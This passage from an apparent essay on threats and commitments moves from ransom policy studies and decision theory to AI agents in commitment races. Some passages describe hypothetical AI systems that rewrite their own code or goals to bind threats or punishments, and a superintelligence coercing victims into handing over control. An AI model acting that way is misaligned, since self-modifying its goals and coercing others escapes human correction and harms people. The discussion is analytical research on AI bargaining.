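But governments did not adopt these policies at random. The eight countries the researchers identified as making concessions are mostly European, and their citizens may travel to different places and attract different kidnappers. It is also hard to know which governments paid. The writer Joel Simon told PopMatters that many governments in continental Europe pay ransoms and never admit it publicly. If the researchers counted some of these governments as refusing to pay, their estimates could be wrong and hard to correct.

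Refusing did not keep Americans safe either. According to Horner, the United States had 84 kidnapping victims after 2001, more than any other country. Sandler says that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, but that many more people would have been kidnapped if it had paid. In the terms used earlier, many of these kidnappings were natural, and paying would have added induced ones.

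The study's title says that governments shouldn't make concessions, but this doesn't follow from the number of kidnappings alone. An increase of 87% means 0.87 induced kidnappings for each natural one. In the running example, paying is the better policy until that ratio reaches nine. More generally, at a ratio of 0.87, paying is better whenever losing the hostage is more than 1.87 times as bad as paying, provided that paying reliably frees the hostage and refusing reliably loses them. The harm of paying has to include whatever the kidnappers do with the money, which may be far worse than losing the money itself.

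*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report by the American think tank New America, gives some idea of the harm that refusing to pay can do to hostages. New America compiled a database of Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Of the American hostages, 43% had died, were still captive or remained unaccounted for, compared with an average of 19% for all Westerners.

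The two sets of figures allow a crude comparison. Suppose 100 kidnappings would happen under a policy of refusing to pay. At the American rate, 43 of the hostages would not come home. If paying raised the number of kidnappings to 187 and the rate fell to the Western average, about 36 would not come home. Paying would then lose fewer hostages, but it would put 87 more people through captivity and give the kidnappers money for other attacks. This comparison attributes the whole difference in survival to policy. Some groups may be more inclined to kill Americans regardless of US policy, in which case paying would save fewer hostages.

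The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a more sceptical conclusion about deterrence. In the early 1970s, its researchers studied hostage incidents in nine countries and found little correlation between a government's policy on negotiating and whether more kidnappings followed (described in Jenkins, 2018, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*). Case studies from so few countries could easily miss an effect of the size that Brandt and colleagues report, so the two findings are less contradictory than they look.

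The two studies also measure different things. RAND compared the policies that governments followed, while Brandt and colleagues estimated the effect of kidnappers' successes. A policy can only deter kidnappers who know about it, believe it and care about concessions, and Jenkins gives reasons to doubt all three in the American case. Kidnappers often made their demands to other governments, or took hostages for attention or as protection against attack. They also had reason to disbelieve the policy, because American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, and the policy never stopped private parties from paying abroad. Jenkins himself helped with cases that ended in a ransom and sees no contradiction in this, since he thinks the policy should bind only the government.

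According to Jenkins, the fate of the kidnappers seems to matter most. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and break up their groups. This is the same remedy as calling the police about the garage owner who rolls boulders, and a government can use it whether or not it pays.

These studies compare governments that concede more often with those that concede less often, or one stated policy with another, so none isolates the effect of an exception. To measure that effect, researchers would need to find governments that generally refuse but concede in a defined class of cases, and check whether kidnappings rose only in that class or in others too.

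The second possibility has anecdotal support. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article that argues for paying ransoms, says jihadists often cite the exchange of five Guantánamo detainees for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier, as proof that the United States makes concessions in the right circumstances. Armies commonly exchange prisoners, so an official could defend the exchange as something other than a ransom. If the article is right, the jihadists ignored that distinction.

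The same article proposes an exception that might not attract more kidnappers, which is to pay them only enough to cover what they spent on seizing and guarding the hostage. If they spent 8 and get 8 back, the hostage goes free and they gain nothing, so the payment gives nobody a reason to start kidnapping. But the government would have to estimate their costs correctly, and kidnappers would have a reason to exaggerate them. Refunding failed kidnappings would also make kidnapping less risky, so it would be safer to pay a little less than 8.

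### Refusers who serve as an example

In the reputation models, a few targets who never give in protect ordinary targets, because threateners can't tell them apart. But a threatener can also punish those who refuse in order to frighten the rest of a group, which Stuart Armstrong calls "communal blackmail" in *Blackmail, continued*. His example is American prosecutors, who are often said to pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. For this to work, prosecutors occasionally have to try someone who refuses the deal and seek a ridiculous sentence. Announcing in advance that you will refuse doesn't protect you, because they may then choose you as the example.

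Suppose a threatener that is free to back down faces a refuser while others watch. Punishing the refuser costs the threatener 30, and it gains 10 from each onlooker who keeps paying. Punishment is worthwhile if letting the refuser off would lead more than three onlookers to refuse too. The threatener in the "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma" discussion, who punished rocks to impress his other victims, made the same calculation.

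If everyone in the group were a UDT agent, they would all refuse and there would be no threats. In a mixed group, what a UDT agent should do depends on how many others decide as it does. As with the rocks, threatening everybody is profitable while there are more than three payers for every refuser. In a group of 1,000 in which everyone else pays, ten UDT agents who refuse will each lose 100 without stopping the threats, so they should pay. If 300 UDT agents refuse, the threats become unprofitable, and a threatener that understands this never makes them. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

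A reader objected that UDT agents could protect themselves, however few they were, by proving that they use UDT. Another replied that the people who give in to threats must also recognise the difference. If they don't understand why a UDT agent went unpunished, they may conclude that anybody can refuse, so the threatener still has to punish it. The threatener can safely leave the agent alone only if they understand that its escape gives them no reason to refuse.

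A third reader doubted that prosecutors would notice any of this, since they seem to follow a fixed script of threatening everyone with many charges and then going easy on those who plead guilty. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works. One reader said that 90% or more of cases may end in plea bargains, and that the courts couldn't cope if all of those went to trial. Defendants could therefore overwhelm the system by refusing together, but each would do better to accept a deal while the others refused. Other readers suggested setting up a fund, or paying whoever would lose least by refusing a deal to refuse it. Either might work without any unusual decision theory, if somebody could collect the money.

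### Opponents who forget

*Blackmail, continued* concerns one threatener facing many targets. A target can also face a series of threateners who learn little from one another. The earlier example of Iran, whose refusals may influence one American administration but not the next, comes from the essay *Iran and FDT* (2026). The essay claims that decades of sanctions and bombing have left Iran much worse off than it could have been.

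In the running example, a refusal that loses the target an extra 90 has to deter more than nine later threats to be worthwhile. If each new government ignores what its predecessor learned, a refusal can deter only threats that would have come before the next change of government. With three threats a year and a change every four years, refusing can be worthwhile in a government's first year but not in its last. A target that knew this would refuse new governments and give in to those near the end of their terms, though governments would soon learn to delay their threats.

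The author also argues that Iran never deliberately committed itself to refusing. Its stance instead grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, the author says, and its rulers can't concede because they would look weak at home. This does set Iran apart from an FDT agent, which would concede when refusing deterred nobody. But it isn't a reason for deterrence to fail. In Kreps and Wilson's model, it makes no difference why a target is unbending, and rulers who would lose power by conceding ought to be more believable than rulers whose only reason to refuse came from game theory. The author also claims that Iran's stubbornness looks irrational to outsiders, which makes it seem more dangerous and invites them to interfere. If so, the reputation that should discourage threats also gives other states a motive to act against Iran.

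The essay's strongest point is that a deal may be possible when Iran's adversaries have real interests of their own. Suppose an adversary would gain 20 from an action that causes the target a loss of 100, even if nobody responded. Any payment between 20 and 100 to prevent the action would then leave both sides better off. The essay calls such bargaining "Coasean", after the economist Ronald Coase, and argues that it often works better than never conceding.

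Its comparison with a more accommodating Iran, which would have hired lobbyists and quietly built up its strength, is untestable speculation about decades of history. Another problem with the case for compromise is that even one concession can invite more threats. In a target's record, a payment that settles a real conflict looks much like one that buys off a blackmailer, and the next threatener may not distinguish between them.

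## When the threatener commits too

A target that commits to refusing hopes that threateners will notice and leave it alone. But a threatener can reason the same way. If it always makes its threat and always punishes refusal, a target that notices does best to pay, so the threatener should commit to this policy whatever the target does. According to this symmetry objection, any reason for the target to ignore the threatener's policy is equally a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's. If both commit, the threatener loses 30 and the target loses 100.

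In the table, each side chooses between a fixed policy and one that adapts to the other side. The threatener's payoff comes first.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays only those who would threaten it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener threatens whatever the target does** | −30, −100 | 10, −10 |
| **Threatener threatens only targets that would pay it** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. In one, the target is committed to refusing and the threatener makes no threat. In the other, the threatener is committed to threatening and the target gives in. The payoffs don't determine which outcome the players will reach.

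The threatener, however, has a safe option that the target lacks. It can always get 0 by leaving refusers alone, so it gains by fixing its policy only if it is more than 75% sure that the target will pay. The target can't choose to be left alone. If the target's policy has no effect on the threatener, paying a fixed threatener is never worse than refusing and may save the target 90. This difference makes fixed threateners rarer than in a symmetrical game, but it doesn't eliminate those who are confident enough of being paid.

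FDT answers the objection when both sides run the same decision procedure. Suppose the procedure is equally likely to be the threatener or the target. If it threatens regardless and also refuses every threat, it loses 65 on average. If it threatens and pays, it averages 0, because the payment only moves 10 from one copy to the other. Making no threats also averages 0, so the procedure gains nothing by threatening. But few targets can be sure that only their own copies will threaten them.

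### Two drivers who both move first

The objection is starker in Chicken, where both drivers are in the same position. As with HawkBot, yielding to a driver who is committed to going straight encourages others to commit too, but a driver who never yields will crash into anyone else who never yields. In the version used earlier, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10 at the other's expense, and each driver loses 100 in a crash.

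Going straight is the better choice if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. Suppose each driver thinks the other is 95% likely to swerve. Each then expects to gain 4.5 on average by going straight and to lose 0.5 by swerving, so both commit to going straight, and they crash. Both calculated correctly, but each was wrong about the other, because the same belief led the other to commit to going straight too.

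A driver who follows FDT might take this into account. Suppose it thinks that some opponents decide exactly as it does and that all the others swerve. It should then go straight only if fewer than one opponent in eleven decides as it does, because above that share it would lose more from crashing into those opponents than it would gain from the others. But the driver needs some way to estimate the share, and opponents who are merely similar to it may or may not count.

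*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) examines a rule for choosing as if one moved first: judge each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent had correctly foreseen it. Two drivers who follow this rule in Chicken both go straight. Gibbard thinks the rule is tempting because "if I go straight, he expects me to go straight" has two meanings. A driver who is sure that her opponent understands her can conclude, on learning that she will go straight, that he expects her to. But it doesn't follow that if she had chosen to swerve, he would have expected that instead, and she would need to believe this to go straight for the reason the rule gives.

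He compares her to someone who adds slowly but reliably and has won prizes of $58 and $67. She can collect them only by marking the right total on a multiple-choice test. She knows that if she is going to conclude the total is $130, then it is $130. It would still be silly to mark $130 just because she would rather have $130 than $125.

An FDT agent would say that its case is sometimes different. If the other driver models the agent's decision procedure and swerves when the model goes straight, then his prediction would have been different had the procedure produced a different choice. The same dependence lets a target deter a blackmailer who forecasts its answer. But if each driver would swerve were the other to go straight, they can't both go straight. So when both do, at least one has misjudged how the other's choice depends on its own.

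Gibbard also describes a clapping game that girls play in Ghana, in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If two robots played it and could read each other's programs, they couldn't both predict each other in time, because then one would always match and the other would always avoid a match. At least one robot would therefore fail to predict the other, even with the other's whole program in view. The better predictor wins this game, but in Chicken a driver who predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so being bad at predicting can help.

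### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself first. He characterizes agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, whichever committed first can get nearly everything.

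Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it knew about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on clock time. An agent can therefore fall behind just by thinking about its opponent before it commits. For example, an agent that commits on Monday without having thought about its opponent can be ahead of one that committed on Sunday after working out what the opponent would do.

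Suppose that another day of thought would save each driver in Chicken from a mistake that lowers its payoff by 15. A driver that commits now while the other waits gets 10 minus 15, or −5. A driver that waits while the other commits gets −10, so a driver that expects the other to commit first if it waits will commit now and accept the mistake. If both waited, they could both swerve, avoid the mistake and get 0. If both commit now, they crash and get −115 each. Kokotajlo calls this a collective action problem, because all the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each is better off committing early.

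He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

Both solutions are standard answers to how two parties should divide the gains from a deal. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other gained nothing, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

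Suppose Ada and Bo have 10 units of fuel to share, each unit is worth 1 to whoever uses it, and Bo has no use for more than 5. Ada could gain at most 10 and Bo at most 5.

| | Ada gets | Bo gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 5 | 5 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67 | 3.33 |

If Ada uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bo uses Nash, they claim 11.67 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully. If they swap standards, they claim only 8.33 and don't fight, but some fuel is left over. The war comes from a disagreement over 1.67 units combined with a commitment to punish severely. A milder response, such as accepting an unfair split with a limited probability, would waste much less.

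Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might be foolish enough to commit themselves like this, because the pressure to commit early acts on agents while they know less than they will later. He also gives reasons why threats could be more common among AI systems than among people. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but luckily she had no way to bind herself to do it. A program can bind itself by changing its code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and may have too few powerful agents around them to worry about their reputations.

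*The Commitment Races problem* presents its claims as strong but weakly held, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. In a note he added in September 2020, he ranked it among the most important things to think about.

One reader objected that a commitment is useless if the other side can't see it. A driver can wear a blindfold to defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw away the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is much like a commitment. A blindfolded driver acts on prior beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice and adjust. Two blindfolded drivers who each think the other is 95% likely to swerve will still crash.

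### The exception for whoever committed first

A target that makes an exception for threateners who had already bound themselves rewards them for winning a commitment race. The exception may also save the target less than it seems to. If the target would lose 100 by refusing and the demand is 10, yielding saves 90. But a threatener who knows about the exception can demand 95, and then yielding saves only 5.

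Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that agents could avoid rash promises by making conditional commitments, such as "I will punish bullies unless I learn that I was wrong about what bullying is." Kokotajlo thinks this helps but doesn't end the race, because an agent still needs time to choose the conditions. While it considers which exceptions to allow, it may realise that a certain opponent will threaten it whatever it does. If it then adds an exception for that opponent, it has given in before they meet.

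*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't have to hurry. It claims that a superintelligence faces only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. The superintelligence must commit before it learns the other side's commitment by simulating them, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that nobody else can simulate the result. Until then, it can think about fairness for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at what the other side has decided.

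Both sides then commit blind, but they can choose moderate demands that are likely to be compatible. In the essay's example, the two sides divide a pie. If each claims 49%, both claims can be met. If each claims 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%, and they end up with 47% each. The extra half point deters gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%, and if that failed, it would do no worse than if it had made a modest claim.

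By the same rule, each side loses three percentage points for every point above half that both claim. If both claim 60%, each gets 20%, and if both claim two thirds, nothing is left. The scheme works well for agents that nearly agree but badly for agents like Ada and Bo, whose claims add up to almost 117% of the fuel.

The essay's author has doubted the argument for patience, because an agent thinking about what to commit to may imagine its opponent accurately enough to learn the opponent's demand by accident. At first the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author raised the possibly fatal flaw described earlier, the exception for agents that turned themselves into rocks before realising that anyone would yield to them for doing so.

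An agent that thinks carefully about that exception can no longer qualify for it, so it would have done better not to think. This brings back the commitment race, which now rewards ignorance as well as speed. If both sides commit in ignorance, neither can use the exception, because neither can yield anymore.

### What an updateless agent does in a race

Being updateless may not remove the need to commit before the threatener does. An updateless agent can wait until a threat arrives and then do whatever would have been best to commit to beforehand, as judged by its prior, but that prior might favour yielding. Kokotajlo points out that an agent that has just become updateless will bully those it already believes will yield, and will give in to demands it already believes are fixed.

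Suppose an updateless agent's prior is that 20% of threateners have fixed their threats and the rest forecast its policy perfectly, and it can't tell them apart. As a target, it pays, because it would lose 10 by paying and an average of 20 by refusing. Suppose it also believes that 80% of targets will pay whatever it does, but can't tell which ones. As a threatener, it threatens everybody, because this gains it 2 on average. If it then threatens another updateless agent whose prior is that only 5% of threateners have fixed their threats, that agent refuses. The threatener loses 30 and the target loses 100, although each followed the best policy by its own prior.

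According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, UDT has an advantage over agents that update. In Chicken, it can bully them or commit to ignoring their bullying, because it in effect decides first. But two UDT agents have to decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. DiGiovanni (2023) likewise argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that being updateless can keep an agent from overlooking an obvious contingency when it commits, but still leaves both agents with a reason not to let their choices depend on each other's demands, which returns them to ordinary simultaneous Chicken.

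Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, thinks this comes from a trade-off that no agent can escape. Others can exploit an agent that lets its actions depend on new information, but an agent that doesn't do this acts on beliefs that may be badly wrong.

He introduces the trade-off with a bet on a coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, provided she predicts you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. The same bet works with a mathematical fact you don't yet know, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. You would then have a reason not to let the answer affect what you do, even though knowing it might be useful elsewhere.

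In Chicken, a driver who watches what the other does and then picks the best reply never crashes, but anyone who knows this can go straight and make that driver swerve. The driver may also learn what the other will do by thinking about the other's incentives, so the question of whether to let its choice depend on the other's comes up early in its thinking.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then decided which information to use, it would make that decision in light of everything it had learned, so its action would still depend on the information. One reader proposed that an agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. The reader was willing to accept some losses in return. Soto doubted that anyone can cleanly separate calculations from observations, and said that agents that follow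 this compromise may meet others that don't.

Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to fear information. Soto accepts this. When he describes agents as scared to learn, he means only that they decide in advance not to let some of their actions depend on certain facts. The trade-off remains, because nothing guarantees that the policies two agents choose in this way will be compatible.

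It's also unclear which agents would last. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its prior to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and eventually goes broke, while more cautious gamblers keep playing. Agents that always adapt avoid that fate, but they may lose most of what they have to bullies.

### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when presented with a commitment. Under his rule of giving in with a limited probability, somebody who makes an unfair demand gains nothing by it, however early they commit. He is especially suspicious of arguments in which the agent with less computing power wins.

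He invented an earlier relative of FDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents had to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He recommends the same suspicion about races in the Ultimatum game. DiGiovanni points out that the analogy is weak. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want the same obvious improvement and only need a way to reach it, such as a program that cooperates if and only if the other program does. In Chicken and the Ultimatum game, the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and better tools for keeping agreements don't settle that disagreement.

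DiGiovanni also considers a policy of committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it avoids conflict only if nearly all agents adopt it and agree on what is fair, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. He sees little reason to rely on the other side doing this, since you are taking care not to choose your policy in response to theirs.

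Agents would be more likely to agree if they all came to reason alike as they grew more capable, but they may have to bargain before they are very capable. Even two agents that accept the same decision theory can model a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. DiGiovanni also doubts that experience will make them reason alike. The success of a bargaining strategy depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn different lessons. A reader objected that an agent might know from the other side's code that the other side refuses high demands. DiGiovanni replied that the agent making the high demand can make the same argument about its own code.

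Soto reversed Yudkowsky's rule in much the same way. The rule gives the other player a reason to adopt Yudkowsky's standard of fairness. But the other player could give Yudkowsky a reason to adopt his standard instead, by punishing people according to how far their standards are from his own. If the other player thinks he deserves 7 of the 10 units, he can reject an even split often enough that Yudkowsky averages less than 3 by insisting on one.

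Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets 9. He said he would refuse every offer below 9 from an opponent who did play it, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto replied that the refuser also loses the 1 unit it could have had. He added that not wanting to reward sophistication is itself a standard of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences should share it.

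Greater intelligence might not help agents coordinate. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. Soto thinks bargaining may be more like playing a copy, since smarter agents find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. He thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligences will coordinate easily from the start.

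Wei Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and says that others got stuck at roughly the same point as he did. He complains that he can't turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general theory, and suggests that in a solution everyone might instead simply try to win the races by being as clever as possible, or mix racing with trading and cooperation. He regards this as a basic challenge to decision theory.

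Kokotajlo's view lies between Yudkowsky's and Wei Dai's. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races gracefully, and he thinks that an agent that understands the problem will want to stop bullying others and stop giving in to bullies. The more agents resist bullying, the less there is to gain from it. But he worries about early AI systems that are built on a textbook theory of rational choice or pick one up early in their development.

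He also takes some comfort from human societies, which mostly work even though people are bad at resisting threats. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Wei Dai is less reassured, because people who exploit others for their labour have to keep them alive and fairly content, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

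Yudkowsky seems right that committing early gains nothing against an agent that can't be made to reward it. But he hasn't shown that agents will know they are facing such an opponent before they commit, or that two agents that both refuse to reward bullying will agree on what bullying is. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of opponents than greedy ones and are therefore less risky. He disagrees with people who treat this outcome as guaranteed.

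### Harm without exploitation

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, he and DiGiovanni at first seemed to disagree about whether an agent can make itself safe from exploitation. Kokotajlo pointed out that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, though both can still be harmed. DiGiovanni accepted this as trivially true, but doubted that an agent could refuse to concede without suffering badly for it.

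In the running example, a target that pays a fixed threatener is exploited and loses 10. If it refuses, it isn't exploited, since the threatener loses 30, but the target loses 100 itself. A target that considers only its own losses would therefore rather be exploited. Kokotajlo notes that even an agent that looks only at consequences might care about fairness for its own sake, and such a target may still prefer to refuse.

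DiGiovanni also disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a threatener must be stupid to punish a refuser at a loss. The threatener may be carrying out a commitment that was profitable on average when it was made, as it was for the threatener who punished rocks but came out ahead because enough other victims gave in.

DiGiovanni thinks such commitments will be rare, because only an agent with little to lose, or with values that people would find extreme, is likely to want one. This depends heavily on how much the threatener loses by carrying out a threat. If it loses 30, it has to expect at least three targets in four to pay, but if it loses 1, it breaks even when one target in eleven pays. A threatener that loses very little by punishing can therefore go on harming refusers even when nearly everybody refuses.

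## Building AI agents that face threats

People need a contract, a forfeit or a reputation to commit themselves, but an AI agent can commit itself by changing its own code, and others may be able to check the result. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before play begins. A target could submit a program that refuses every demand, and a threatener that read the program would see that it had nothing to gain from a threat. Language models can already read such programs fairly well, and the best scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about strategies written as code.

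It is even possible to prove what small programs will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes eight short programs and gives machine-checked proofs of how every pair of them would play. People wrote some of the proofs and a language-model agent wrote others. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that even with ordinary code, the other side may be unable to inspect all of it, or someone may change it after the inspection. If a target can swap in a different program once the threatener has looked, a refusal written into the inspected code is weak evidence that the target will refuse.

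The ability to copy an AI agent can help either the threatener or the target. A threatener that has a copy of the target can send the copy the same demand 1,000 times and estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often the target gives in. Forecasts this accurate make refusing the better policy for the target. But the threatener can also try 1,000 different demands on the copy and send the target whichever one worked.

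### Kokotajlo's worries and hopes

Kokotajlo also worries that AI systems could make more extreme commitments than people do. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions Inigo Montoya, a fictional swordsman who commits his life to revenge only after someone murders his father. An AI system could, without any such provocation, adopt a rule of punishing a single offence forever.

Reputation is also a weaker defence against more devastating threats. A child has good reason not to hand over his lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. But a target who could lose everything to one threat may care little about deterring later ones. Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats and destructive fights happen among people, especially where there is no government, and that AI systems should do better than people.

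He is optimistic mostly because of how he expects AI systems to develop. Agents that look only at the consequences of each choice are the most likely to bully others and to give in to bullies, and he thinks AI systems won't start out that way unless somebody builds them to. They will probably pick up some defences against exploitation as they develop, and they can learn from how human cultures have dealt with oaths and fairness. If many agents have such defences, a bully wastes its resources and the others may gang up on it.

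Wei Dai is less hopeful, because AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better at handling threats than people, who often give in. Many future threats will also be unlike anything in human history. Kokotajlo shares this last worry. When he imagines AI leading to a really nasty conflict, it is mostly because the systems deferred to people or because people, perhaps without realising it, built systems that looked only at consequences.

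### A detector for exploitation

One design Kokotajlo suggests is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a rule against being exploited. A learned classifier estimates whether taking each option would amount to being exploited, and the agent rejects any option that scores too high. Alternatively, the agent could treat being exploited as a huge loss, which might have the same effect.

The detector's weakness is that adversaries can search for demands it misses. A detector that misses one exploitative demand in a thousand will do well against ordinary threateners, but a threatener with a copy of it can generate demands until it misses one, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Kokotajlo answers that the detector could count any demand found this way as exploitation, whatever its terms. The agent would then be vulnerable only to adversaries it didn't know were simulating it. He admits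 that an agent facing much more intelligent adversaries is probably in trouble anyway.

The detector can also reject honest deals. If it rejects one in twenty, each deal is worth 10 to the agent, and the agent gets 200 honest offers for every exploitative demand, then the agent loses 100 in good deals for each payment of 10 it avoids. In that case, the detector is worth having only if catching one demand deters more than nine others.

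Kokotajlo would let the agent revise the detector as its moral reasoning improves, but would also apply the detector to that reasoning, so that nobody could persuade the agent to drop its defences. Even a perfect detector wouldn't protect the agent from a threatener that carries out its threats even when doing so leaves it worse off.

### Making concession costly

Another approach is to change the agent's goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI system that at first cares only about making paperclips. It realises that blackmailers could control it by threatening to destroy paperclips or kill people it has come to care about. It therefore rewrites its goals so that it counts giving in to blackmail as enormously bad in itself, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know this.

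According to Miller and colleagues, an AI system will usually want to change its goals only if the change looks beneficial by its current goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goals.

This protection works like Donald's pride in Schwarz's example, but a threatener that can read the penalty knows how much harm to threaten. In the running example, an agent that counts conceding as an extra loss of 95 treats paying 10 as a loss of 105, so it refuses when the harm is 100 but pays if the threatener can do 120 in harm. A larger penalty prevents this but makes the agent refuse even when the threat is unresponsive and the harm is terrible.

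Threateners can change their goals too. Miller and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion by Steve Omohundro that an AI system might give itself a desire for costly revenge to deter attacks. A threatener could make its threats believable in the same way. If the threatener and the target both changed their goals before seeing what the other had done, the threatener would lose 30 and the target 100, measured by their original goals.

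Being able to change its goals can also make an agent's reputation less valuable. An agent that publicly breaks a promise could regain trust by rewriting its goals so that it would keep the next one. So it has less to lose by breaking its word, and others have less reason to rely on its reputation.

### Commitments that can change

An agent that commits early may not have thought of everything that matters, such as the possibility that another agent has a different idea of fairness. Macé and colleagues describe open-minded agents, which revise their plans when they think of a new possibility. Closed-minded agents keep to their plans and may get stuck if they discover a rule that makes a planned action impossible.

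But an open-minded agent can't always be safe from exploitation, as in Alice's game of Chicken, where a normal predictor could make her yield by getting her to think of "crazy" predictors. The problem could be serious for language-model agents, since anyone who can send them a message can give them new ideas.

The agent's choice depends heavily on how likely it considers a possibility it has only just thought of. If Alice considered crazy predictors as likely as normal ones, she would lose 5 on average by going straight and only 1 by yielding, so she would yield. One proposal is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. An agent that considered committed threateners four times as common as bluffers would still do so after thinking of a third kind. But this doesn't determine how common the agent should consider the third kind, and Alice's choice depends on whether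 she thinks crazy predictors make up more than a tenth of the total. Critics also object that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

Being closed-minded may also be better if other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, because the policy is then a more effective commitment. Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded for this reason.

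The Boomerang protocol instead delays the moment when commitments become binding. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, and can withdraw them for a fixed time. Before that time is up, each agent submits its final decision in a scrambled form that others can check later but can't read yet. The decision may depend on what happens to commitments that become final earlier, but not later ones. Anyone who learns an agent's decision too early can cancel its commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep the decision secret.

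In one example, two drivers, Alice and Bob, each lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later, before noticing her commitment. Without the protocol they would crash, but under it Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps her commitment and he swerves.

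An additional rule lets Bob offer Alice the option to make her decision depend on a commitment he makes later. He could commit to stopping his car, publicly admitting that she is the tougher driver, and paying her 1 if she stops too. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20.

The protocol fails if agents can make more convincing commitments elsewhere. An agent might also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision publicly and having a trusted proxy submit it. And Bob could still go straight, hoping that Alice would back down. Even if everyone follows the protocol, it favours whoever commits first. In the running example, if the threatener published its threat before the target published its refusal, the target would be in Bob's position. It would probably avoid losing 100 but would still pay 10.

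Developers could also leave the choice of a bargaining rule to later, more capable systems, which Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both favour to some extent. An early system would study cooperation in general without thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to. It would choose a rule only once it understood the subject better. This would reduce the pressure to commit early, but Soto's trade-off would remain, and the later systems would have to be good at this kind of reasoning.

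*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) offers some evidence about that. It contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects including decision theory and AI safety, each rated by experts. More capable models generally judged the critiques better, but letting models reason at length didn't usually help. Later systems may therefore judge bargaining rules better, but giving today's systems more time to think may not be enough.

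### Surrogate goals

The designs so far try to influence when the agent concedes. A surrogate goal makes the threatened action less harmful without changing when the agent concedes. The agent's owner gives it an additional goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money, so that threateners can target this goal instead of something the owner cares about.

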